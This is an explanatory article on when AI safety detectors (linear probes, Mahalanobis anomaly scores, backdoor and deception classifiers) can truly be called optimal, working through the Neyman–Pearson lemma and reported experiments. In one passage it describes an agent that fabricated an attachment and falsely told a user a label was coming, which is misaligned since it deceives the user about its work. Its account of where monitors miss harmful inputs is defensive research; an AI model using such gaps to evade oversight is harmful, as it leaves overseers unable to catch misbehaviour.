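# Distributional Assumptions Behind Optimality Claims for AI Safety Detectors

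## What does it mean to call a detector optimal?

An AI safety detector is a program that checks the inputs, outputs or internal states of an AI system and flags anything that looks harmful. Developers use detectors to block dangerous requests and to catch models that mislead their users. Papers that introduce detectors often call them "optimal", "most powerful" or "certified". These terms have exact meanings in statistics, and each applies only under assumptions about how benign and harmful data are distributed.

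Four kinds of detector come up often. One is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to flag a harmful request before the model produces an unsafe answer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the simplest form of probe as a direction in the space of activations, where an input's score is how far its activations reach along that direction.

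An anomaly score measures how unusual an input is compared with ordinary data, and it needs no examples of harm. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests one on agents that operate a computer from screenshots. The score is the Mahalanobis distance between the agent's internal state and its average state on clean screens, which is the distance in standard deviations, corrected for correlations. A large distance raises an alarm.

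A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody planted in a model, and its trigger is the input pattern that activates it. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) cites a traffic-sign model that reads a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. A backdoor detector has to flag the stickered sign or, in another version of the task, the whole model.

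Deception classifiers flag misleading outputs. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent wrote its own text file, sent it under the original filename and told the user that the printable label was on its way. A deception classifier should flag that claim. The kinds of detector overlap in practice. The classifiers in *AgentDecept* are probes, and the backdoor detector in *IDEA* uses a Mahalanobis distance as its first filter.

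### Scores, thresholds and error rates

All of these programs compute a numerical score for each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that trigger an alarm. The true positive rate (TPR), which statisticians call power, is the share of harmful inputs that do.

Neither the true positive rate (TPR) nor the false positive rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a TPR of 100%. Yet Pichler and colleagues observed that almost all papers on backdoor defences report results only on backdoored models, so readers cannot tell how often the defence would flag a clean model.

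Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random benign one. It is 0.5 for a score unrelated to harm and 1 for a score that separates the classes perfectly. AUROC is the metric that papers quote most readily, but it averages TPR over all false positive rates, including those too high to use in practice.

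### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Suppose an operator can tolerate a false positive rate of 1%. Many possible detectors have that rate, but some catch more harm than others. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) worked out which one catches the most.

Write p₀(x) for how probable an input x is under the benign distribution and p₁(x) for how probable it is under the harmful one. The likelihood ratio is p₁(x)/p₀(x). The lemma states that, among all tests with the same FPR, none has a higher TPR than the test that raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a cut-off η, with η set to give the chosen FPR. This is the most powerful test for those two distributions. (With discrete data many inputs can tie exactly at the cut-off. The test then flips a weighted coin for them, so that the FPR comes out right.)

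To prove this, let A be the set of inputs that the likelihood-ratio test flags, and let B be the set that a rival detector flags at the same FPR. A and B have the same benign probability, so what remains of each after we remove the inputs they share also has equal benign probability, say b. Every input left in A has a likelihood ratio of at least η, so the harmful probability there is at least ηb. Every input left in B lies outside A and has a ratio of at most η, so the harmful probability there is at most ηb. Adding the shared inputs back raises both harmful probabilities by the same amount, so the likelihood-ratio test flags harmful inputs at least as often as the rival does.

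The argument requires knowing p₀ and p₁ exactly, but it doesn't require bell curves, linear rules or any other particular shape. Neyman and Pearson state that this part of their theory concerns "simple" hypotheses, meaning those with a "completely specified probability law". Knowing more about the distribution can make a test more sensitive. In one of their examples, a statistician has five measurements from a normal population with a known mean and wants to test whether the spread is larger than assumed, at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the true spread is double the assumed value, the best test misses the increase 42% of the time. A test based on the ordinary sample variance, which doesn't use the known mean, misses it 49% of the time.

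They also showed that a single best test may not exist when the alternative is less definite. One example is testing whether the mean of a normal population with known spread has moved. If the mean can only have moved up, the test that flags high sample averages is best however far it moved, and if it can only have moved down, the best test flags low averages. If it could have moved either way, no single test is best against both possibilities.

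### Overlap sets a floor on error

Even the most powerful test makes mistakes whenever benign and harmful data overlap. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two distributions are by the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

If half of all inputs are harmful, a detector's error rate is ½ × FPR + ½ × (1 − TPR), or ½ × (1 − (TPR − FPR)). TPR and FPR are the probabilities of the same event, an alarm, under the two distributions, so their difference cannot exceed TV. The lowest possible error is therefore (1 − TV)/2, and the likelihood-ratio test with η = 1 reaches it. Pichler and colleagues prove this bound for a backdoor detector that knows both distributions, which is a far easier task than any real defender faces. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023),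 a graduate text, states that some error is certain unless the two distributions have "essentially disjoint support".

The floor also depends on which data the detector uses. *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026), a numerical analysis paper that reviews the same material, includes the standard result that processing data can easily lower the TV between two distributions but can never raise it. A probe computes its score from the activations at one layer, so a proof that it makes the best possible use of those activations does not show whether another layer, or the text itself, would separate the classes better.

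### A worked example: two bell curves, three standard deviations apart

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for benign inputs and mean 3 for harmful inputs. The separation d′, the distance between the means in standard deviations, is 3. This is a good detector by the standards of the field, and it is also the easiest case because both distributions are given.

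The likelihood ratio here is e^(3x − 4.5), which increases with the score x. Any threshold on the score is therefore also a threshold on the likelihood ratio, so raising an alarm above a score threshold is the most powerful test at every FPR. The two density curves cross at 1.5. A harmful score is above that point 93.3% of the time and a benign score 6.7% of the time, so the TV is about 0.87 and the minimum error is 6.7%. The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful score exceeds a random benign one. The difference between the two scores has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is about 0.98.

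A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can still have a TPR of only 75% at a 1% FPR, which means it misses a quarter of harmful inputs. No other decision rule based on the same score can achieve a higher TPR at that FPR.

A smaller share of the detector's alarms are correct when harm is rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is harmful, so a million inputs contain 100 harmful ones. The detector catches 75 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

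| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Harmful inputs caught, per million inputs | False alarms, per million inputs | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 6.7% | 93% | 93 | 66,800 | 0.14% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 75 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% | 46 | 1,000 | 4.4% |
| 4.25 | 0.001% | 11% | 11 | 11 | 50% |

An operator who wants half of all alarms to be real must accept missing nearly nine in ten harmful inputs. All four rows describe a most powerful test, but the lemma only compares detectors at a fixed FPR and does not guarantee that any available FPR is tolerable. Neyman and Pearson also acknowledged that their rules keep errors rare over a long run of cases but cannot show whether a particular verdict is right.

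Real scores can differ greatly from normal curves. The probe for false statements in *AgentDecept* has an AUROC of 0.979, almost the same as in the worked example. Two normal curves of equal spread with that AUROC would give a TPR of about 71% at a 1% FPR, but Zhang and colleagues measured 18.9%. The TPR rose to 56.8% at a 2% FPR and to 100% at 5%. The sample is small (37 deceptive runs, so 18.9% is seven of them), and the FPR is measured per conversation turn while the TPR is measured per whole run. Because an honest run has many turns that could each set off a false alarm, the share of honest runs flagged is probably above 1%, which would make the comparison worse for the probe. The likely explanation for the low TPR is a handful of honest turns with very high scores, which barely lower the AUROC but force the threshold so high at a 1% FPR that the probe misses most deceptive runs.

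### Four claims that share one word

A paper that calls its detector optimal may be making any of four claims. We can distinguish them by changing only the harmful scores in the worked example, which may now centre on +3, on −3, or on a mixture of both.

#### Most powerful for two named distributions

The Neyman–Pearson lemma can show that a detector is optimal for a specified pair of benign and harmful score distributions. For example, the rule "alarm above 2.33" is the most powerful test at a 1% FPR when harmful scores centre on +3. If they actually centre on −3, the same rule catches about five harmful inputs in a hundred million. The proof is still valid and the FPR is still 1%, but the proof does not show that the data follow the specified distributions.

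*Steer-to-Detect* (2026) makes a claim of this type for its detector of machine-written text. It assumes that the model's internal representations, as points on a sphere, cluster around one mean direction for human text and another for machine text, and that both clusters are equally tight (a shared-concentration von Mises-Fisher model). Under that assumption, the likelihood ratio depends only on a projection onto the difference between the two mean directions, so by the lemma that projection is the most powerful score. If one cluster were tighter than the other, the best direction would be different. The deployed detector also uses estimated means, which the lemma does not cover.

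*ChainMark* (2026), a paper on watermarks in generated text, qualifies its optimality claim in a way that more papers should. Each observation depends on its neighbours, but the proof replaces the true joint distribution with one that treats the observations as independent. The paper therefore claims approximate optimality within that simplified class, and adds that this is "not strict Neyman–Pearson optimality" against the true distribution.

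Sometimes nobody can specify the harmful distribution. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) look for secret collusion among AI agents when the colluding subgroup is unknown. Their harmful distribution depends on which agents collude and how strong the signal is. A test that is best against every possibility would be "uniformly most powerful". They know of no such test for this problem and doubt that one exists. Consistent with that doubt, no single statistic performed best across all tasks in their experiments.

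#### Best within a family of rules

A designer may search only among rules of a certain form, usually linear ones, and prove that one of them is best. Sadeghi and Becker use the Fisher discriminant, the direction with the largest ratio of variance between the classes to variance within them (the core of linear discriminant analysis). Ranking directions by this ratio requires only means and covariances. But a rule outside the family might do better, and the direction with the largest ratio might not have the highest TPR at 1% FPR, which is what an operator cares about. Neither can happen if both classes are normal with the same covariance. In that case, Sadeghi and Becker note, no score of any form has a higher AUROC than the Fisher discriminant.

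The gap can be wide, as in the worked example, where half the harmful scores centre on +3 and half on −3. A linear rule can flag scores on only one side, so its TPR at a 1% FPR is at most about 37%, and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. A rule that flags scores far from zero in either direction has a TPR of 66% at the same FPR.

#### Best in the worst case

Here the designer names a set of distributions and proves a guarantee that holds for every member. Pichler and colleagues define backdoor detection this way, requiring the detector to keep its error below a stated level for every pair of clean and backdoored distributions in an allowed set. In the worked example, the set could contain two distributions, one centred on +3 and the other on −3. Flagging scores beyond 2.58 in either direction keeps the FPR at 1% and gives a TPR of 66% in both cases, and no test with that FPR can guarantee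 a higher TPR for both. Someone who knew which case was true could reach 75% at the same FPR.

The real harmful distribution has not been proved to belong to the set. Making the set very large does not solve this problem. Pichler and colleagues show that if the set contains every pair of distinct distributions, and the data can take infinitely many values, the guaranteed error is one half. Some pairs in such a set are almost identical, so their TV is close to 0 and even the best possible detector does little better than random guessing.

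#### A guarantee on false alarms alone

Many detectors described as certified or provable come with a theorem about only the FPR. *RPP* (2026), whose title uses the word "certified" for its detection of poisoned samples, guarantees that after calibration on n clean examples, the FPR is at most the chosen level plus 1/(n + 1). *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) likewise calibrates its monitor to control the share of safe sequences that it wrongly flags. These guarantees are useful, and they assume only that future benign data resemble the calibration data, so they need no model of harm.

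A guarantee on the false positive rate (FPR) does not establish how much a detector catches. A program that ignores its input and raises an alarm at random 1% of the time has a valid FPR guarantee of 1%, and its true positive rate (TPR) is also 1%. Kou and colleagues guarantee an FPR of at most 1% on clean steps of their screen-operating agent, but their evidence that *IDEA* catches backdoors comes from experiments with five families of trigger. They also prove a detectability result for the probabilities the model assigns to actions, but they call it a heuristic for the internal states that the detector measures.

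One paper can make two of these claims, each about a different detector. In *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) bound the FPR of a detector that a defender can build. They also derive a uniformly most powerful rule for the case where the clean and backdoored distributions are both known. They point out that a defender does not know the backdoored distribution, and that nobody can prove anything about detection power without assumptions about that distribution.

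## When is a linear probe the best possible detector?

A linear probe's score is wᵀx, a sum of the activations x weighted by w. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the probe is the most powerful test at every false positive rate only if the likelihood ratio depends on wᵀx alone and never falls as wᵀx rises. The usual argument that this condition holds assumes the shared-covariance Gaussian model, in which both classes are normally distributed with different means and the same covariance matrix.

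### Why the covariances have to be equal

Let the benign class have mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, the matrix that lists the variance of every activation and the covariance of every pair. The harmful class has mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁. The logarithm of a normal density is −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) plus a constant. (Without the −½, this product is the squared Mahalanobis distance.) Subtracting the benign log density from the harmful one gives

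log p₁(x)/p₀(x) = ½ xᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)x + (Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ − Σ₀⁻¹μ₀)ᵀx + constant

The first term is quadratic in x, and it vanishes for every input only if Σ₀ = Σ₁. With a shared covariance Σ, only a weighted sum of the activations remains, and its weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) give the discriminant direction. Raising an alarm when this sum exceeds a threshold is then the most powerful test, so a neural network trained on the same activations could not do better.

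Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give the AUROC of a linear probe with any direction w under this model. The separation along w is d′ = wᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀)/√(wᵀΣw), and the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal CDF. The discriminant direction has the largest d′.

If two uncorrelated activations have variances 1 and 25, and harm raises the mean of each by 3, the mean difference is (3, 3). A probe that uses this difference as its weights counts both activations equally. The discriminant direction divides each difference by the activation's variance, so the first activation gets 25 times the weight of the second.

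| Score | d′ | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activation alone | 3.00 | 0.983 | 75% |
| Second activation alone | 0.60 | 0.66 | 4% |
| Difference-in-means | 1.18 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Discriminant direction | 3.06 | 0.985 | 77% |

Difference-in-means does much worse here than a probe that ignores the second activation, because it includes all of that activation's noise. The discriminant direction gives the noisy activation only a small weight, which helps slightly.

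### Three ways to choose the weights

Difference-in-means uses μ₁ − μ₀ as its direction. This matches the discriminant direction when all activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and more generally when μ₁ − μ₀ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying it by Σ changes only its length.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) estimates the two means and the shared covariance, then computes Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) from the estimates. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of harm equal wᵀx + b and picks the w and b that make the training labels most probable, without modeling the distribution of the activations.

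*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), a study of how LLaMA-2 language models represent true and false statements, proves that logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) find the same direction under certain assumptions. The two classes must follow N(θ, Σ) and N(−θ, Σ), with an invertible Σ, and data must be unlimited. The proof rescales the space so that the noise is equal in every direction. The classes then differ only along the rescaled mean difference, so the weights fitted by logistic regression must lie along it. Undoing the rescaling gives a multiple of Σ⁻¹θ, which is the LDA direction.

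The theorem as printed restricts the weights to length 1, which makes its conclusion generally false because the rescaling distorts the set of allowed weights. The theorem holds for ordinary logistic regression, which has no such restriction.

The agreement can fail to hold on real datasets because they are finite. When there are fewer examples than activation dimensions, some linear rule usually separates the training data perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker point out that logistic regression then tends towards the rule with the widest margin between the classes as the penalty on large weights shrinks to zero.

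The discriminant direction also requires the covariance in deployment to match the covariance in training. Suppose the two variances in the worked example swap after training, so that the first activation becomes the noisy one. The AUROC of the old discriminant direction falls from 0.985 to 0.67, while difference-in-means stays at 0.80. Marks and Tegmark handle this by correcting for covariance only when they test a probe on the dataset it came from, and using the plain mean difference everywhere else. On their two larger models, the plain mean difference generalised to new datasets about as well as logistic regression.

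### Estimating the covariance

A covariance matrix for 3,072 activations has about 4.7 million distinct entries. LDA has to estimate them all and then invert the matrix, which magnifies errors in the directions where the estimated variance is too small.

Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, calculate how large the errors in the estimated covariance matrix get. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, 20,000 examples with 3,072 activations each give estimated variances from 0.37 to 1.94 along the matrix's principal axes. LDA would give extra weight to the directions with low estimates, although their true variance is the same as in every other direction. With 1.2 million examples, the estimates range only from 0.90 to 1.10.

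With very little data, estimation errors can make identical classes look separable. Hai and Li simulated two identical classes with 768 activations and 300 examples. The true separation was zero, but the standard estimate was 3.24, which would imply an AUROC of about 0.99. Estimating the mean difference separately on two halves of the data gave an AUROC of 0.50.

Shrinkage reduces errors in the estimated covariance matrix by mixing it with a simpler matrix, usually one with equal variances and no correlations. No shrinkage gives LDA, and full shrinkage towards that matrix gives difference-in-means. With partial shrinkage, the probe corrects for large, well-measured variances but mostly not for small ones. Researchers can compute the amount of shrinkage from the data with the Ledoit–Wolf method or tune it on held-out examples.

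Sadeghi and Becker measured the whole range between the two ends, using directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They had fewer examples than activations, so the estimated covariance had no inverse and they could not use unshrunk LDA. The best probes weighted the estimated covariance and the simple matrix roughly equally and had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The plain mean difference had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. Ignoring the covariance can therefore worsen detection in real activations as much as it does in the worked example.

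### A result about editing that sounds like one about detection

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, proved that difference-in-means is "worst-case optimal" for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what the model does. This doesn't contradict the table above, because the table is about detection.

A researcher may have labels for a concept, such as truth, while the model internally uses a related concept that nobody has identified. EleutherAI assumes only that the model reads its concept with a linear rule that predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess would. Any such rule must give a higher average score to the class labelled 1, so its weights have a positive inner product with the mean difference. Adding the mean difference to the activations therefore always pushes the unknown rule in the intended direction. Adding any other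 direction would push some rule that meets the assumption the wrong way.

This argument does not involve noise, which determines how well a probe detects. In the worked example, the mean difference (3, 3) is the worst-case optimal edit, but as a probe it has an AUROC of 0.80 when 0.985 is achievable.

Experiments support this distinction. Marks and Tegmark trained a logistic regression probe and a mean-difference probe on statements about cities. The two probes classified Spanish translations as true or false about equally well, but their directions had different effects when used to try to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false translations as true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the mean-difference direction scored 0.77.

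Sadeghi and Becker compared steering directions at the same level of side effects, measured by how much each direction changed the model's predictions on neutral text. The best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. So a direction's success at steering is weak evidence that it makes a good detector, and vice versa.

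EleutherAI also notes that difference-in-means is unusually reliable at reading concepts when the data shift, but doesn't explain why. The example with swapped variances suggests this may be because the mean difference doesn't use the covariance, which may change.

### When the means are equal

Suppose an activation x is normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes, but its variance is 1 on benign inputs and 25 on harmful ones. A linear probe on x alone can only rank inputs by x or −x, and both rankings have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Adding more normal activations doesn't help if the class means are still equal, because every weighted sum of them then has the same centre in both classes.

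Only the quadratic term in the likelihood ratio now distinguishes harmful inputs from harmless ones, so the most powerful test flags inputs far from zero in either direction. Its AUROC is 0.87, and it catches 61% of harmful inputs at a 1% false positive rate.

Only the AUROC is at chance here. A linear rule that flags high values of x catches 32% of harmful inputs at a 1% FPR, because the harmful class extends further into the upper tail. But standard training would not find that rule. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues showing that, for the usual training losses, the best linear predictor is a constant if the class means are equal. Logistic regression with unlimited data would therefore set every weight to zero.

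In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate in the opposite direction from statements of the form "x is smaller than y". Pooling the two sets largely cancels the mean differences along that direction, so a linear probe has to find another direction that separates true from false the same way in both sets. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two sets separated in the same direction.

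### Do nonlinear probes do better in practice?

If the likelihood ratio in real activations has useful quadratic or other nonlinear terms, a flexible classifier with enough data should beat a linear one. Three papers from 2026 compare the two and get different results.

| Paper | What the probe has to tell apart | Examples | Linear AUROC | Nonlinear AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Factual and hallucinated answers | 4,135 to 20,000 | 0.952 | Within 0.002 of linear |
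| Hai and Li | Demographic groups mentioned in a sentence | 300 | 0.67 to 0.73 when 30% of sentences mention one | Median loss of 0.015 or 0.068 across all settings |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Whether an appended "True" or "False" is right | 643,000 to 1.2 million | 0.61 to 0.71 | 0.69 to 0.76 |

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) make the strongest case for linear probes in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They fed paired factual and hallucinated answers from three datasets to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token. Averaged over the nine model-dataset pairs, the AUROC was 0.834 for the mean difference, 0.920 for LDA with shrinkage, and 0.952 for logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights. Shrinkage LDA closed about 73% of the gap between the mean difference and logistic regression. A small neural network never differed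 from logistic regression by more than 0.002.

The 73% figure doesn't fully support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the apparent need for complex probes mostly reflects the difficulty of estimating a covariance. The mean difference doesn't use a covariance, so the move from 0.834 to 0.920 shows that correcting for covariance helps, but not how much estimation error lowers performance. The probes at both ends of the gap are also linear, so the figure doesn't show whether a curved boundary would do better.

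The paper also reports that detection falls to 0.499 once the mean-difference direction is removed from the activations. For linear probes, this would happen with any data, because removing that direction makes the class means equal, and the theorem about constant predictors then implies that a linear probe can't outperform a constant. The neural network comparison is much better evidence, because a network could have used structure that a linear probe cannot.

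Hai and Li trained probes to tell which of two demographic groups a sentence mentions, for instance a man or a woman. They used six models, four attributes and three levels of "purity", the share of sentences that mention a group at all. With 300 examples per setting, the median AUROC of a small neural network was 0.015 below the linear probe's, and that of a support vector machine with curved boundaries was 0.068 below. The network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only 4 of 72 settings, and the support vector machine did so in none.

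I think this is weak evidence about the shape of the classes. In a third of the settings, every sentence mentioned a group, and the linear probes in the paper's main tests on such sentences already scored 1.000, leaving no room for improvement. In the rest, 300 examples are very few for a flexible classifier, and Hai and Li attribute the losses to variance in the fit. Their result is good guidance for someone with 300 labelled examples, but it can't show what the best possible detector would look like.

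Bhandari and colleagues used far more data, sampling up to 32 answers to each of 20,000 trivia questions from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They appended "True" or "False" to each answer and used the probe to classify whether that label was correct. A small neural network beat LDA by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on all three models.

Another experiment tested whether poor covariance estimates could explain the gap. For two of the models, moving from 20,000 examples to the full training set closed 41% and 25% of it. With the full set, the Ledoit–Wolf method chose almost no shrinkage, and tuning the amount by hand raised the test AUROC by at most 0.010, so the rest of the gap has some other cause.

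The labels are a likely reason for a linear probe to fail. Suppose each answer is followed by "True" or "False", and the probe must detect whether that word is right. Suppose also that the model's activations encode the answer's correctness along one direction and the appended word along another, and add the two. The "right" class then contains correct answers followed by "True" and wrong answers followed by "False", and the other class contains the opposite pairings. Both classes have the same mean, so every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, while a network can separate the classes by multiplying the two features.

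The neural network's advantage may therefore come from combining two features that the model represents linearly, a possibility Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge. They chose labels that balance the four pairings so that a probe can't succeed on the length or style of an answer alone, but this choice also handicaps linear probes. A fairer test would train both kinds of probe on plain correct-or-wrong labels, with just as much data.

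### Is the Gaussian model false but good enough?

Linear probes can be defended even if activations are not normally distributed, because this may make little difference. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, tests rejected normality for both classes in all nine conditions, but a neural network did no better than the linear probe.

The Gaussian model is sufficient but not necessary for a linear probe to be optimal. In Hai and Li's theory, sentences that mention no group form a third cluster halfway between the other two. Each class is then a mixture of two normal distributions, but the likelihood ratio still increases with the same linear score, so no nonlinear probe can do better.

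The theory also shows that a weak linear probe can already perform as well as any probe could. When 30% of sentences mention a group, 49% of random pairs with one sentence from each class contain no mention. The probe can only guess on those pairs, so its AUROC can't exceed about 0.755 even if it ranks every other pair correctly. A more complex probe wouldn't help, because the sentences don't contain the missing information.

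The reply is convincing for the data researchers have tested it on, but those data are narrow. Lee and colleagues used answers that came with the datasets. In a small pilot with 817 answers that a model generated itself, the mean-difference direction from the dataset answers had an AUROC of 0.477, no better than guessing. Directions from different datasets were also nearly perpendicular. A probe can be the best detector for one dataset and useless on the next. Deception probes face the same problem, and an adversary who chooses the inputs can cause such shifts in the data on purpose.

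A tie between a neural network and a linear probe also doesn't prove that the probe is optimal. It shows only that one network, given a few thousand examples, did not improve on the probe. The network clearly outperformed the probe in only one of the three papers, which was also the only one with hundreds of examples per activation. That result may be due to the unusual labels or the extra data, and the published comparisons cannot separate the two.

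These comparisons also use AUROC, which can be high even when the TPR at a 1% FPR is low, as it was for the false-statement probe in *AgentDecept*. A neural network that matches a linear probe on AUROC could therefore be much better or much worse at the threshold an operator would use.

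## What do anomaly scores assume about the data?

Training a probe requires labelled examples of harm. Developers often have none, because an attacker keeps the trigger secret or because the failure they fear has not happened yet. They can instead fit a distribution to benign inputs and flag any new input that is improbable under it.

The choice of anomaly score implies a harmful distribution p₁, even though p₁ isn't estimated as it would be for a likelihood ratio. This assumption usually goes unstated. The threshold adds an assumption about the tail of the benign distribution p₀, where there is little data.

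### The Mahalanobis score and its threshold

To compute the score, a developer runs benign inputs through the model, records d activations for each, and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a new input x, the developer subtracts μ and multiplies the result by Σ^(−1/2). This step, called whitening, rescales the space so that benign data have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squares of the whitened values z₁ to z_d:

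D² = z₁² + … + z_d² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

If benign activations are normally distributed, the whitened values are independent standard normal variables. The sum of d squares of such variables has, by definition, a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, so the developer can look up a threshold. With two activations, 1% of benign inputs have a D² above 9.2. With 768 activations, 1% have a D² above 862. (This assumes an accurate covariance matrix, which may require shrinkage.)

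*How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) fits a normal distribution to the activations at each layer of three language models to find the layers at which odd sentences look unusual. Under a normal distribution, flagging large distances is the same as flagging low densities. Li and colleagues acknowledge that activations are sometimes not normal, but defend the choice by arguing that the normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given mean and covariance and so makes the fewest assumptions. That is a reasonable default for ranking sentences, as they did, but a chi-square threshold also requires the fitted distribution to be accurate in the tail.

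Suppose a random factor stretches or shrinks each benign input's deviation from the mean, with the same factor for all of its activations. A standard model of this kind is the multivariate t distribution. With 5 degrees of freedom, and with the same mean and covariance as before, the chi-square threshold produces these false positive rates:

| Activations | Threshold on D² for a 1% FPR if data are normal | Actual FPR with the heavier tails |
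|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2 | 3% |
| 10 | 23.2 | 7% |
| 100 | 135.8 | 18% |
| 768 | 862 | 25% |

The error grows with the number of activations because D² for normally distributed data varies less relative to its mean as that number rises. With 768 activations, D² has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of 39, so the 1% threshold is only 12% above the mean. A random stretch easily moves D² by more than that.

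Real activations can have tails of this kind. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) compared the lengths of image classifiers' feature vectors with the lengths that the fitted normal model predicts. The lengths for SwinV2-B had heavier tails than the normal model allows. Other classifiers on which the Mahalanobis score detects poorly had similar tails, while ViT-augreg, on which it detects very well, roughly matched the prediction. To correct this, *Mahalanobis++* rescales the feature vectors to equal length, which removes the variation.

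A developer can also set the threshold at the 99th percentile of D² on held-out benign inputs instead of taking it from the chi-square table. Like the other calibrated detectors, this one then has an FPR close to 1% whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as benign inputs don't change. Heavy tails still reduce detection because they raise the threshold. In the two-activation example, it rises from 9.2 to 15.9, so the detector no longer flags harmful inputs with a D² between those values.

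### Low density compared with what?

A density-based detector raises an alarm when p₀(x) falls below some level, or equivalently when 1/p₀(x) rises above one. The most powerful test uses p₁(x)/p₀(x) instead. The two scores match, up to a constant factor, only if p₁ is the same everywhere, meaning that harmful inputs are spread uniformly over the space. (The space also has to be bounded, since no uniform distribution covers an infinite one.)

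Some other harmful distributions lead to the same ranking of inputs, including the earlier example with equal means and a larger variance for harmful inputs. In general, the likelihood ratio must depend only on the benign density and rise as that density falls. For the Mahalanobis score, harmful inputs must therefore be equally likely in every whitened direction. A backdoor that always pushes activations the same way violates this condition, so the Mahalanobis score detects fewer harmful inputs than the likelihood ratio would.

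Whether a distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and the side length x has probability density 2x, so small cubes are rare. An inspector wants to flag the 1% of cubes with the lowest probability density.

| Measurement | Density on benign cubes | Cubes flagged at a 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Side length x | 2x | Sides under 0.10 m |
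| Face area a = x² | 1 everywhere | None stands out |
| Volume v = x³ | ⅔ v^(−1/3) | Sides over 0.995 m |

The three measurements carry the same information, since each determines the other two. But an inspector who records lengths flags the smallest cubes, while one who records volumes flags the largest. They flag different cubes because, by the change-of-variables formula, replacing x with f(x) divides the density at each point by |f′(x)|, so density falls where f stretches the axis and rises where f compresses it.

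A likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because changing the measurement divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. If defective cubes have uniformly distributed side lengths, the ratio is 1/(2x) whether the inspector records lengths, areas or volumes. Flagging low density in length or volume amounts to guessing that defects are uniformly distributed in that measurement.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that the problem is general. In one dimension, transforming a variable by its cumulative distribution function makes its density uniform, as switching from length to area does here. In any number of dimensions, changing a single coordinate can give the points almost any densities. With two or more dimensions, some changes swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution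 unchanged. So training a network to produce normally distributed features would not determine which inputs count as anomalies. These results assume that the developer knows p₀ perfectly, so more data would not solve the problem.

This is a worst-case argument. Le Lan and Dinh accept that developers rarely choose coordinates that would defeat their own detector, and a representation that happens to place harmful cases in low-density regions will work well. The proof shows that this success depends on the representation and the anomalies together, so the developer has to check both.

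Linear changes of coordinates don't affect which inputs look most unusual, because they divide the density by the same factor everywhere and leave the Mahalanobis distance unchanged. Neural network layers are nonlinear, so the choice of layer matters. Li and colleagues tested whether the density score ranked an unacceptable sentence as more unusual than its acceptable counterpart. The best layer was the 9th of 12 in BERT, the 11th in RoBERTa and the 6th in XLNet.

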